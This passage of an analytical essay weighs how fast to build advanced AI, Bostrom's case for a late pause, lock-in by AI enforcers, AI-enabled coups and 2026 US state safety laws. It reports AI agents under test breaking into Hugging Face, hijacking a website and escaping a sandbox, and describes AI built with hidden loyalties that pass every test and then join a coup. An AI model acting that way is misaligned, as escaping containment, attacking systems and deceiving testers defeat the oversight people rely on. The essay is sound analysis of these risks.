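The result also requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. An AI boom could be unbalanced in the same way, since it might multiply the speed of research without making legislatures or safety inspectors any quicker. Thorstad's second objection still applies, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments respond well, and they cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley that finds the actual response far from ideal.

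### When speed itself adds danger

The danger discussed so far is a state risk, which comes from having a technology. Inventing a technology can also bring a transition risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave AI as an example in slides they presented in January 2025.

Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the time people need to finish the same developments, so the total risk is roughly proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). The table starts with ten dangerous experiments, run one a year, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, which gives a total risk of 9.6%. It then shows how the total risk changes if people run all ten in five years.

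| ζ | Yearly risk at double speed | Total risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 18.5% |

When ζ is 1, the experiments are like trigger pulls in Russian roulette. Running them faster doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping before the last one lowers it. When ζ is above 1, running the experiments faster makes each one more dangerous.

For AI, ζ could plausibly be above or below 1. A method for reading a model's internal workings might protect against many models at once, just as testing sewage can protect a city against viruses from several laboratories. That favours speed, because people would need to maintain the protection for fewer years. But developers learn from each model how to make the next one safer, and they learn less if they start the next one before they have studied the last. ζ is also more likely to be above 1 in a race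 if competition leads companies to cut their safety work. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the balance companies strike between speed and safety depends on market structure and institutions as well as technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) qualify their conclusion in their December revision, writing that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage of the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth reduces state risk but adds transition risk, so the safest speed can be finite. It is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

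The safest speed can be very slow, however. Suppose that ζ is 2, that a ten-year transition to advanced AI would carry a risk of about 10%, and that other dangers add 0.1% per year until the transition is complete. A transition lasting T years then has a total risk of roughly 1/T + 0.001T. Transitions of ten years and a hundred years each carry a risk of about 11%, while the safest transition takes about 32 years and carries a risk of about 6%. With McAleese's much lower figure of 0.003% per year for the other dangers, the safest transition would take more than 180 years. Both results are consistent with the claim that some progress is safer than none, so that claim gives little guidance on how fast to build AI.

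### Bostrom's case for a late pause

All these calculations measure the survival of humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asks what would be best for the people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of a disease. Such a patient may sensibly accept a high risk of dying in surgery.

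His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without it. If it succeeds, it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live about another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

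This holds for any risk below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom then considers delaying AI while it becomes safer, using Binder's method but replacing the yearly existential risk with ordinary deaths. If people have an average of 40 years left, they die at a rate of 2.5% per year. If the AI risk again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about eight months. The earlier calculation made the same assumptions about AI but used a 0.1% yearly risk to humanity, and it gave 29 years. Almost all of the difference comes from counting deaths from old age as a harm of delay. Those deaths are a real loss, but they do not bring humanity closer to extinction.

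Long delays are best in this model when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves quickly, people soon have most of the benefit, and if it hardly improves, they gain little by waiting. Valuing later years less than earlier ones generally lengthens the best delay, but can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much better. People's reluctance to gamble with their lives lengthens it further, though usually not by much.

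In a further version, Bostrom divides the wait into two stages. Before anyone can build superintelligence, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once a system is ready, they can test it directly and use its abilities to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months of this second stage, fast progress for perhaps another year, and much slower progress after that. In many cases, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years just before full use of the system. In some, it is even best to hurry through the first stage to reach the second. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

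The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. In another version, nobody knows at first where the system's risk falls between 1% and 99%, and a series of imperfect tests gradually separates the terrible systems from the better ones. People launch sooner when the tests go well and later when they go badly. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

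Bostrom's proposal also assumes that researchers can keep the system contained while they study it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time. If a more capable system could escape the same way, the stage at which Bostrom wants people to slow down would already be dangerous, and hurrying towards it would leave less time to improve containment.

The larger dispute is about whose interests count. Bostrom says he has left the interests of future generations for later work, and he notes that his own *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that very long delays could be right for someone who counts those interests. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom can disown any reckless policy as merely the result of one perspective, although he chose which perspective to publish first. Häggström also thinks Bostrom's paper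 misdescribes people alive today, many of whom care whether humanity continues. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

Häggström would want the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery comparison makes this omission hard to defend, since a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses. Bostrom allows that an old person might prefer superintelligence to arrive later for a grandchild's sake, but replies that a young person might prefer it to arrive earlier for a grandparent's. His discussion covers concern for living relatives but leaves out concern for humanity's future.

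Medicine might also treat ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment would justify a much longer wait. If it cut the death rate by 90%, the best delay in the example above would rise from eight months to almost 24 years. Someone who cares only about people now alive could therefore favour medical research and a slow approach to AI, if the research seemed likely to succeed in time.

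### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty that, as Bostrom describes it, would indefinitely ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure to support it, and research into better AI algorithms. Even so, they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, and suggest using genetic engineering to create exceptionally intelligent people who could guide the transition. McAleese also thought smarter researchers might help alignment more than they helped AI progress, because developers can build a powerful system by trial and error, while aligning one may take foresight.

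Their disagreement with Bostrom is mostly about the size of the risk and how quickly it would fall. In his own model, never launching is best if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it. Suppose a ban lasts 50 years, halves the risk from AI, and exposes humanity to a background risk of 0.1% per year in the meantime. If the AI risk is 95% now, the ban raises humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If the AI risk is 10% now, the ban raises it from 90% to only 90.4%, and any harm from enforcing the ban could easily cancel the gain.

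A permanent ban can also be rational for someone much less pessimistic. *The Economics of p(doom)* models a person who weighs the wealth AI could bring against the risk of extinction, and finds that in some cases she would prefer that nobody ever develop it. But a permanent ban gives up AI's help against other dangers, so it lowers long-run risk only if people find another way to deal with them.

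The practical difficulty with a ban is enforcement. Bostrom lists ways it could go wrong: work could move to secret programmes or less careful countries, armies could gain AI through a national security exemption, and the system needed to police everyone could become totalitarian. He also warns of a hardware overhang, and fears that a temporary ban would become permanent because each generation would find its own reasons to wait. He doesn't assign probabilities to these outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that most of these outcomes are possible and still prefer a ban, since they think the alternative is almost certain death.

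### Pausing in practice

The pauses of 2026 were far shorter than anything in these models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

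The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The company is continuing smaller-scale research, and its rivals have not stopped. At McAleese's rate of one percentage point per year, three extra days of alignment research would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.01 percentage points. The delay will do more good than that only if Anthropic's staff spend the six weeks on protective work they would otherwise have put off, or if other companies follow Anthropic's example.

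*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates what a longer delay could achieve. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. It uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, in which this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI.

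In the model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and researching safety. Each advance brings a transition risk, and the AI systems already in use carry a state risk that continues during a pause. State risk would matter more if *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) is right that AI could cause a catastrophe through gradually accumulating harm as well as through one decisive event.

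Time therefore helps only if people use it to make AI safer. In Gan's main policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety, then resumes its original development path with a delay of up to a year. Its computing power quadruples each year, so after a one-year delay it can do the same capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In this version, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

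The delay is limited to 12 months because a rival could take the lead if the company waited longer. The policy also has to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% each month, in line with a cap the AI Futures Project has suggested. This cap still allows substantial risk over time, since a 1% risk each month adds up to 26% over 30 months.

Nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Gan assumes that a company devoting all its computing power to safety could halve the danger every 2.9 months. If the danger actually fell at less than about 57% of that rate, no policy could meet both the cap on monthly risk and the 12-month limit. Regulators would then have to accept more danger or let a rival catch up, unless the rival agreed to slow down too.

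Gan's results also complicate Bostrom's advice to pause late. Research on a finished system may well be more productive, but it comes too late to prevent an accident during development. But a company can pause alone only for as long as its lead lasts, which Bostrom puts at a few months. If it uses up that lead on early pauses, it may have none left when it has a superintelligent system to test.

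## Would protection by AI last, and who would control it?

Even a safe and well-timed AI would do little to protect humanity in the long run if people later switched it off or its aims changed. Risk has to stay low long after the people who first reduced it have died.

### Coordination between generations

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad calls this a coordination problem between generations. Suppose people want existential risk to average one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten. To offset that, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk.

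Thorstad doubts that successive generations would cooperate. Keeping risk so low may require large sacrifices, if it is possible at all. Each generation would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from extinction, so it would have to care unusually strongly about people it will never meet, and most people are impatient and only moderately altruistic. One generation also can't do much to monitor the next or punish it for acting selfishly.

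Even occasional carelessness would raise the average risk far above the target. If risk stays at the target of one in a million for 99 of every 100 centuries but rises to 10% in the other, the average is about 0.1% per century, a thousand times the target.

### How AI could make a goal last

An AI enforcer might solve this problem because it would not have to die or hand over to a successor. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI could keep an institution faithful to a goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim this would be feasible, not that it is likely. They assume AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, but do not assume superintelligence. The goal could be a ban on certain weapons, a rule that people must make major decisions democratically, or reverence for one religion.

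The institution would first have to preserve its goal. Writing preserves words, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. The institution could instead store an entire AI system that had discussed the goal at length with the founders, and start a fresh copy whenever a hard case came up. Storing several digital copies would also make errors very rare. If each copy has a 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, and the system uses the majority value, three copies reduce the chance of an error to about 0.03%, and five reduce it to about 0.001%. Keeping the copies on different continents protects them from local disasters.

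The institution would also need workers who pursued its goal. Governments now rely on officials and soldiers, who have their own aims and sometimes stage coups. AI systems could replace them all if developers solved alignment. Finnveden and colleagues think a fairly easy version of alignment would be enough, since the systems would need only human-level ability and the institution could take as long as it liked to check them. They expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world if developers fail even at that.

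An AI that keeps learning might gradually change its aims. To prevent this, the institution could often reset its systems to their original state and have fresh copies inspect the experienced ones. It could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders and check whether they reached the same decision. If an idea repeatedly changed the systems' aims, the institution could prevent them from encountering it. In the extreme case, it could stop all work in philosophy and technology.

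Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. If an asteroid impact filled the sky with dust for years, AI systems could keep running on nuclear power. To prevent a revolt, the institution could assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly comparable to that of a human brain, and Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to fall a lot. They think lighter surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for space without permission.

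They consider the arguments about storage and survival solid, but they are less sure that the systems' aims can be kept fixed, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. The claim that an institution could last a million years on Earth is easier to defend, since it could do so by allowing nothing to change. Over trillions of years, it might meet a stronger alien civilisation.

History gives little support for such confidence. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that earlier regimes fell to foreign enemies, succession crises and disloyal supporters, none of which would threaten a worldwide institution run by loyal AI. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes the hardest step, which is for the institution to gain unchallenged military and economic power or for most of the world's powers to agree to give it that power. *Weak point in "most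 important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the blog's case that this could be the most important century in history. That case had relied partly on Riedel's informal notes. *AGI and Lock-in* fills in much of the missing detail, but nobody can test in advance a claim that spans a million years.

If the method worked, it would remove most of the coordination problem, because an AI enforcer could compel a hundred thousand generations to make sacrifices without having to persuade them. Thorstad also asks what limits ethics places on binding future people who had no voice in the agreement. Unlike a treaty, an enforcer of this kind would give those people no way to withdraw.

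### The price of permanence

The same methods would preserve almost any goal. If the great powers of 1750 had had such an institution, they might have made slavery permanent. Founders today could make a mistake that seems equally obvious to their descendants, who could not correct it.

Permanent protection can do more harm than good even when nobody has made a mistake. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a future in which small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. In their example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from such an attack this century from 1% to zero. But it would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

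Let a future without the world government be worth 100 if humanity survives. A 99% chance of that is worth 99. With the world government, humanity certainly avoids the attack, but the future is worth only 95. MacAskill and Assadi split the difference into two parts:

gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, K is the value of the future if people avoid one, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the world without and with the new government. The safety gain is 0.01 × 100, or 1 point. The change in the quality of the future is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5 points. The world government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 4 points, although it removes an existential risk.

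The result depends on the danger lasting only one century. If the terrorists' weapons remained available, the risk would return, but a permanent government would presumably keep preventing it. The next table is based on the assumption that nearly all the future's value comes after the dangerous period.

| Extinction risk without the world government | Value without it | Value with it |
|---|---|---|
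| 1%, this century only | 99 | 95 |
| 1% per century for six centuries | 94.1 | 95 |
| 1% per century for twenty centuries | 81.8 | 95 |

A world government can therefore be a good remedy for a state risk even if it is a poor one for a transition risk. To justify a permanent loss of freedom, its supporters would have to show that the danger will last for centuries and that no milder remedy will be found in the meantime. Filters and sterilising lamps might be such a remedy.

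The example is part of a wider argument against what Bostrom named Maxipok, the rule that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this makes sense only if nearly all possible futures are either almost worthless or extremely good, a view they call Dichotomy. The permanent 5% loss in the example falls between these extremes.

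One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation would keep improving until it was close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments. Another defence is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it. Few people would give up a world of a hundred billion free and happy people for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But misery doesn't seem to have a similar limit. Ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad, so futures could still differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

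The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be a thousand times better than almost any other, so that only futures devoted to it matter. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but point out that several groups might divide up space among themselves. If a group with 30% of the resources used them in the best way and the others did not, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, rather than almost none or almost all of it.

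MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and that it could preserve differences much smaller than a catastrophe. If so, Maxipok can't be defended by saying that the effects of anything short of a catastrophe fade with time. They suggest avoiding harmful lock-in and improving whatever lock-in does occur, as well as reducing existential risk.

The case against Dichotomy is persuasive, but the proposed alternative is harder to apply than Maxipok. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the argument, objected that nobody knows whether stopping AI or pressing on with it would lower existential risk. Knowing which treaty would leave the world 5% better in ten thousand years must be at least as hard. The argument is more useful as a warning about proposals like the world government, which could manage risk very well and still be the wrong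 choice.

### Who would hold the power?

Worse outcomes are possible than a world government that reduces the future's value by 5%. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse.

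Davidson and colleagues describe several ways that one person or a small group could use AI to seize or keep power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Those systems would pass every test and then take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack until nobody could stop them.

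A temporary seizure of power could become permanent. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who secures ten years in office, uses them to gain another twenty, and within that time obtains AI that can make the regime permanent.

An AI system that protects against other dangers could make a coup easier. A system that finds secret weapons laboratories could also find opposition meetings, and one able to disarm any government could disarm a government that resists a coup. The better the system works, the more a would-be dictator gains by capturing it. An estimate of the system's effect on risk has to include the chance that someone captures it.

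People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even dictators have some reason to educate their subjects and avoid enraging them.

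If AI does most of the work, this need disappears. Companies that insist on human managers lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries. As wages shrink, people have less money to influence what companies make, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention. Elections might continue while AI systems write the laws, advise the politicians and police the streets.

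These changes would reinforce one another, because companies could spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion. Remedies could also create new weaknesses. If the state supported everyone whose job had disappeared, people would rely on it for their income at a time when it no longer needed them. People might eventually be unable to get even the land and energy they needed to survive.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, so aligning individual systems would not prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

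If they are right, humanity could get worse at managing risk even as the technology for it improved. A government that relied on the output of machines instead of healthy workers would lose much less in an epidemic, so it would have less reason to pay for vaccines or early warning. Citizens who noticed the protection failing would have little power to get it fixed.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people would resist a slide towards disaster. The feedback in these scenarios only makes matters worse, whereas real societies also produce strikes, protest movements and new laws. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can ruin a sound one by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to make them powerless may organise before it does.

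Kulveit and colleagues expect economic pressure to wear down resistance, and they think AI policing could stop a protest before it began. Their disagreement with Jedlička is therefore largely about timing. Strikes and votes could work while companies and governments still need people, but they would become less effective as that need faded. Jedlička himself expects the conflict over AI to be one of its most disruptive effects. A violent struggle might preserve human influence and still raise the risk of war.

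### Keeping a way out

One remedy is to divide control. MacAskill and Assadi want no single country or company to dominate the institutions that govern advanced AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies check their best systems for hidden loyalties and share them with several independent groups, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

Suppose five governments jointly run a protective system, and any three of them can direct it. If each has a 10% chance of becoming tyrannical, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one government were in charge. The same rule keeps one or two reluctant governments from blocking action against a real threat. But the lower risk depends heavily on the governments' independence. If all five bought their AI from one company, a single hidden loyalty in that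 AI could compromise them all.

Another remedy is to make commitments reversible. MacAskill and Assadi suggest clauses that require governments to reauthorise major treaties, and a temporary ban on claiming territory in space. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. AI would then protect the voting process without determining its outcome.

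Renewable protection brings back part of Thorstad's problem, because a later generation could vote to end it. Suppose existential risk is 0.1% per century with the protection, but 10% in any century when people fail to renew it. Permanent protection would avoid these lapses, but it might contain a mistake that leaves the future worthless. If people could correct such mistakes at once under renewable protection, Thorstad's model gives the conditions under which permanent protection would be better.

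| Chance that each century renews the protection | Average risk per century | Permanence is better if the chance of a disastrous mistake is below |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.11% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 91% |

The table is surprisingly favourable to permanence. If the protection would otherwise have a 1% chance of lapsing each century, making it permanent would be worth accepting almost an even chance of locking in a worthless future. But a locked-in future could be much worse than worthless, for instance if a cruel regime kept huge numbers of people alive in misery. And the people estimating the chance of a mistake would usually be those proposing permanence, who have a strong motive to think they are right.

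Governments could choose something between these extremes, such as making a narrow ban on the most dangerous weapons very hard to repeal and leaving everything else open. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may even be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later.

AI could also help people judge these arrangements before they commit to them. MacAskill and Assadi hope for widespread moral reflection, with AI's help, before any lock-in. AI might reveal that a proposed rule would have terrible effects in cases its designers had not considered, but this would not stop designers who wanted those effects. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without relying on more AI, in which case the reviewers could approve a mistake they did not understand.

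### Whose values define the danger?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to an earlier step in the argument, the definition of existential risk. They argue that the field's most influential work combines three unusual beliefs: that people should try to become something more than human, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the distant future matter most. Under Bostrom's definition, if people lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without much new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree.

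Cremer and Kemp also argue that the definition influences the remedy. Someone who regards technological stagnation as a catastrophe will be reluctant to ban a dangerous technology, and may prefer to build it and control everyone who could misuse it. Their main example is Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers whether some inventions might require constant surveillance of the whole population. They call the harm a remedy can do "response risk", and point out that governments have often used real threats to justify lasting emergency powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the threat of nuclear war led it to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

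A study of natural disasters found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. This is only a correlation, and badly prepared governments may be more likely to use such powers. But the historical examples still show that the danger is real.

Their objection also applies to the world government example, because somebody has to judge how much the loss of freedom reduces the value of the future, and arithmetic can't show whether 5% is the right figure. Someone who puts the loss at 0.5% should support the government even if the danger lasts only one century, while someone who puts it at 40% should oppose it even if the danger lasts for twenty.

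Ord proposes that humanity should first reach existential security and then spend a long time reflecting on what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot know whether they have protected humanity's potential until they have decided what that potential is. They would separate the study of what could kill everyone from the debate about which societies are worth having, and put proposed remedies before assemblies of ordinary citizens.

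Much of the case for reducing risk still holds despite this objection. Cremer and Kemp accept that extinction is bad on most moral views, though not always because of the people who would never be born. A government can want its citizens to survive a pandemic, or want AI that does not kill them, without any theory about the distant future. The objection is much stronger against permanent arrangements that a small group designs to secure its own idea of a good future.

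Citizens' assemblies would give more people a say in these decisions and might reject some dangerous proposals. They would not fully answer Thorstad's question about binding later generations, because most of the people a permanent arrangement would bind have not been born. An assembly could represent them better by letting them change its decision, but they might then abandon the protection.

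## Does present work to shape AI build lasting institutions?

Nobody has yet built a protective AI that could bind later generations. By late 2026, people working to shape AI had helped create more ordinary institutions: company safety frameworks, three US state laws, government testing offices and groups of outside evaluators. These contribute to long-run risk management if they change what companies do, outlast the governments and managers who set them up, and help against dangers other than AI.

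### Promises with legal force

A safety framework is a company's published plan for handling the worst risks from its most capable models. It sets thresholds, such as a model becoming good enough at hacking to do serious damage, and lists the precautions the company will take when a model crosses one. The leading developers first published these plans voluntarily. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required them from any developer that earns more than $500 million a year and trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must also follow its own framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025).

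The frameworks have to address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Each company still decides how cautious to be.

The first dispute over California's new AI safety law came within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had placed in its "high" category for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that the company's own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied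 on indirect ones. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The complaint came too late to affect the release, but because of the law, outsiders had a written promise to hold the company to, and the company faced possible fines of millions of dollars. SB 53 also gives every company a reason to make its next promise vaguer, and a developer may do so as long as it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

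Companies have already loosened some of their most important promises. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if certain red lines were crossed. OpenAI and Anthropic still announced short pauses later in 2026, but no law required them to pause.

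### Incident reports and audits

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". Most incidents qualify only if they do serious harm, such as when a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards can also qualify, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

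A state official told a hearing in August that the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack voluntarily. Its agents had also hijacked a German website in May, but that became public only when Reuters reported it months later. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

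Even the reports that the law requires would teach outsiders little at first. The public can't request them, and the state will publish only an anonymised summary once a year, starting in January 2027. Secrecy protects details that attackers could use, but it also stops other developers from learning quickly from a mistake. Employees could reveal what companies leave out, though Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects.

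New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The comparison of audits and whistleblower rules comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some main duties from 2028 |
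| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous channel inside the company |

A shorter deadline helps only if the law requires the incident to be reported. New York's definition of a reportable incident is close to California's, so the state might not have heard about the Hugging Face attack any sooner. But New York is also creating an office that can write further rules, including new reporting duties, without new legislation.

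In Illinois, an independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the results within 30 days. An auditor could use evidence that outsiders never see to settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. However, a company that had promised very little could pass easily. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest companies that these rules cover have $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that.

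California considered audits twice before Illinois adopted them. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis from July 2025, but lawmakers later removed the requirement. A former OpenAI employee, speaking to Mission Local, guessed that SB 1047 would have brought state policy forward by about two years.

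The July attack shifted California politics towards stricter AI rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked the state to strengthen SB 53. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the vetoed SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state also enacted SB 813, which creates a system of independent organisations to assess AI models. According to a California Assembly analysis, these organisations could judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

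In November, a state report went further. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists its recommendations, which include safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state would also be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. These are proposals, but California produced them within four months of the attack, partly because it already had a law to amend and an agency in charge of it.

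*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this gradual approach. It argues that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Transparency laws help by producing the evidence needed to write better rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules. This argument is sensible, but it depends on the state learning about near misses, and SB 53 mostly requires reports after serious harm, when the evidence is least useful.

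The state laws may not last long enough to improve. In June 2026, two members of Congress from different parties proposed suspending state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it would let the federal government block dangerous models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Whether losing the state laws would reduce protection depends on what Congress put in their place and whether later administrations enforced it.

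### Testers and evaluators

Government offices that test AI have already survived a change of government, but they can drift from their original purpose. Britain's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and its Labour successor renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The Biden administration created an American counterpart, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from the name, and the American office now puts more weight on national security and competitiveness.

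These offices test models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, usually by agreement with the developer. Their work has changed at least some engineering decisions. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the American testers had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, and that it had fixed both within one business day. Neither office can routinely stop a release. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the House proposal for suspending state laws would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. That would make the programmes it covered harder for a new president to close.

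Independent evaluators sometimes see more, but only what a company agrees to show them. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack, OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity in May.

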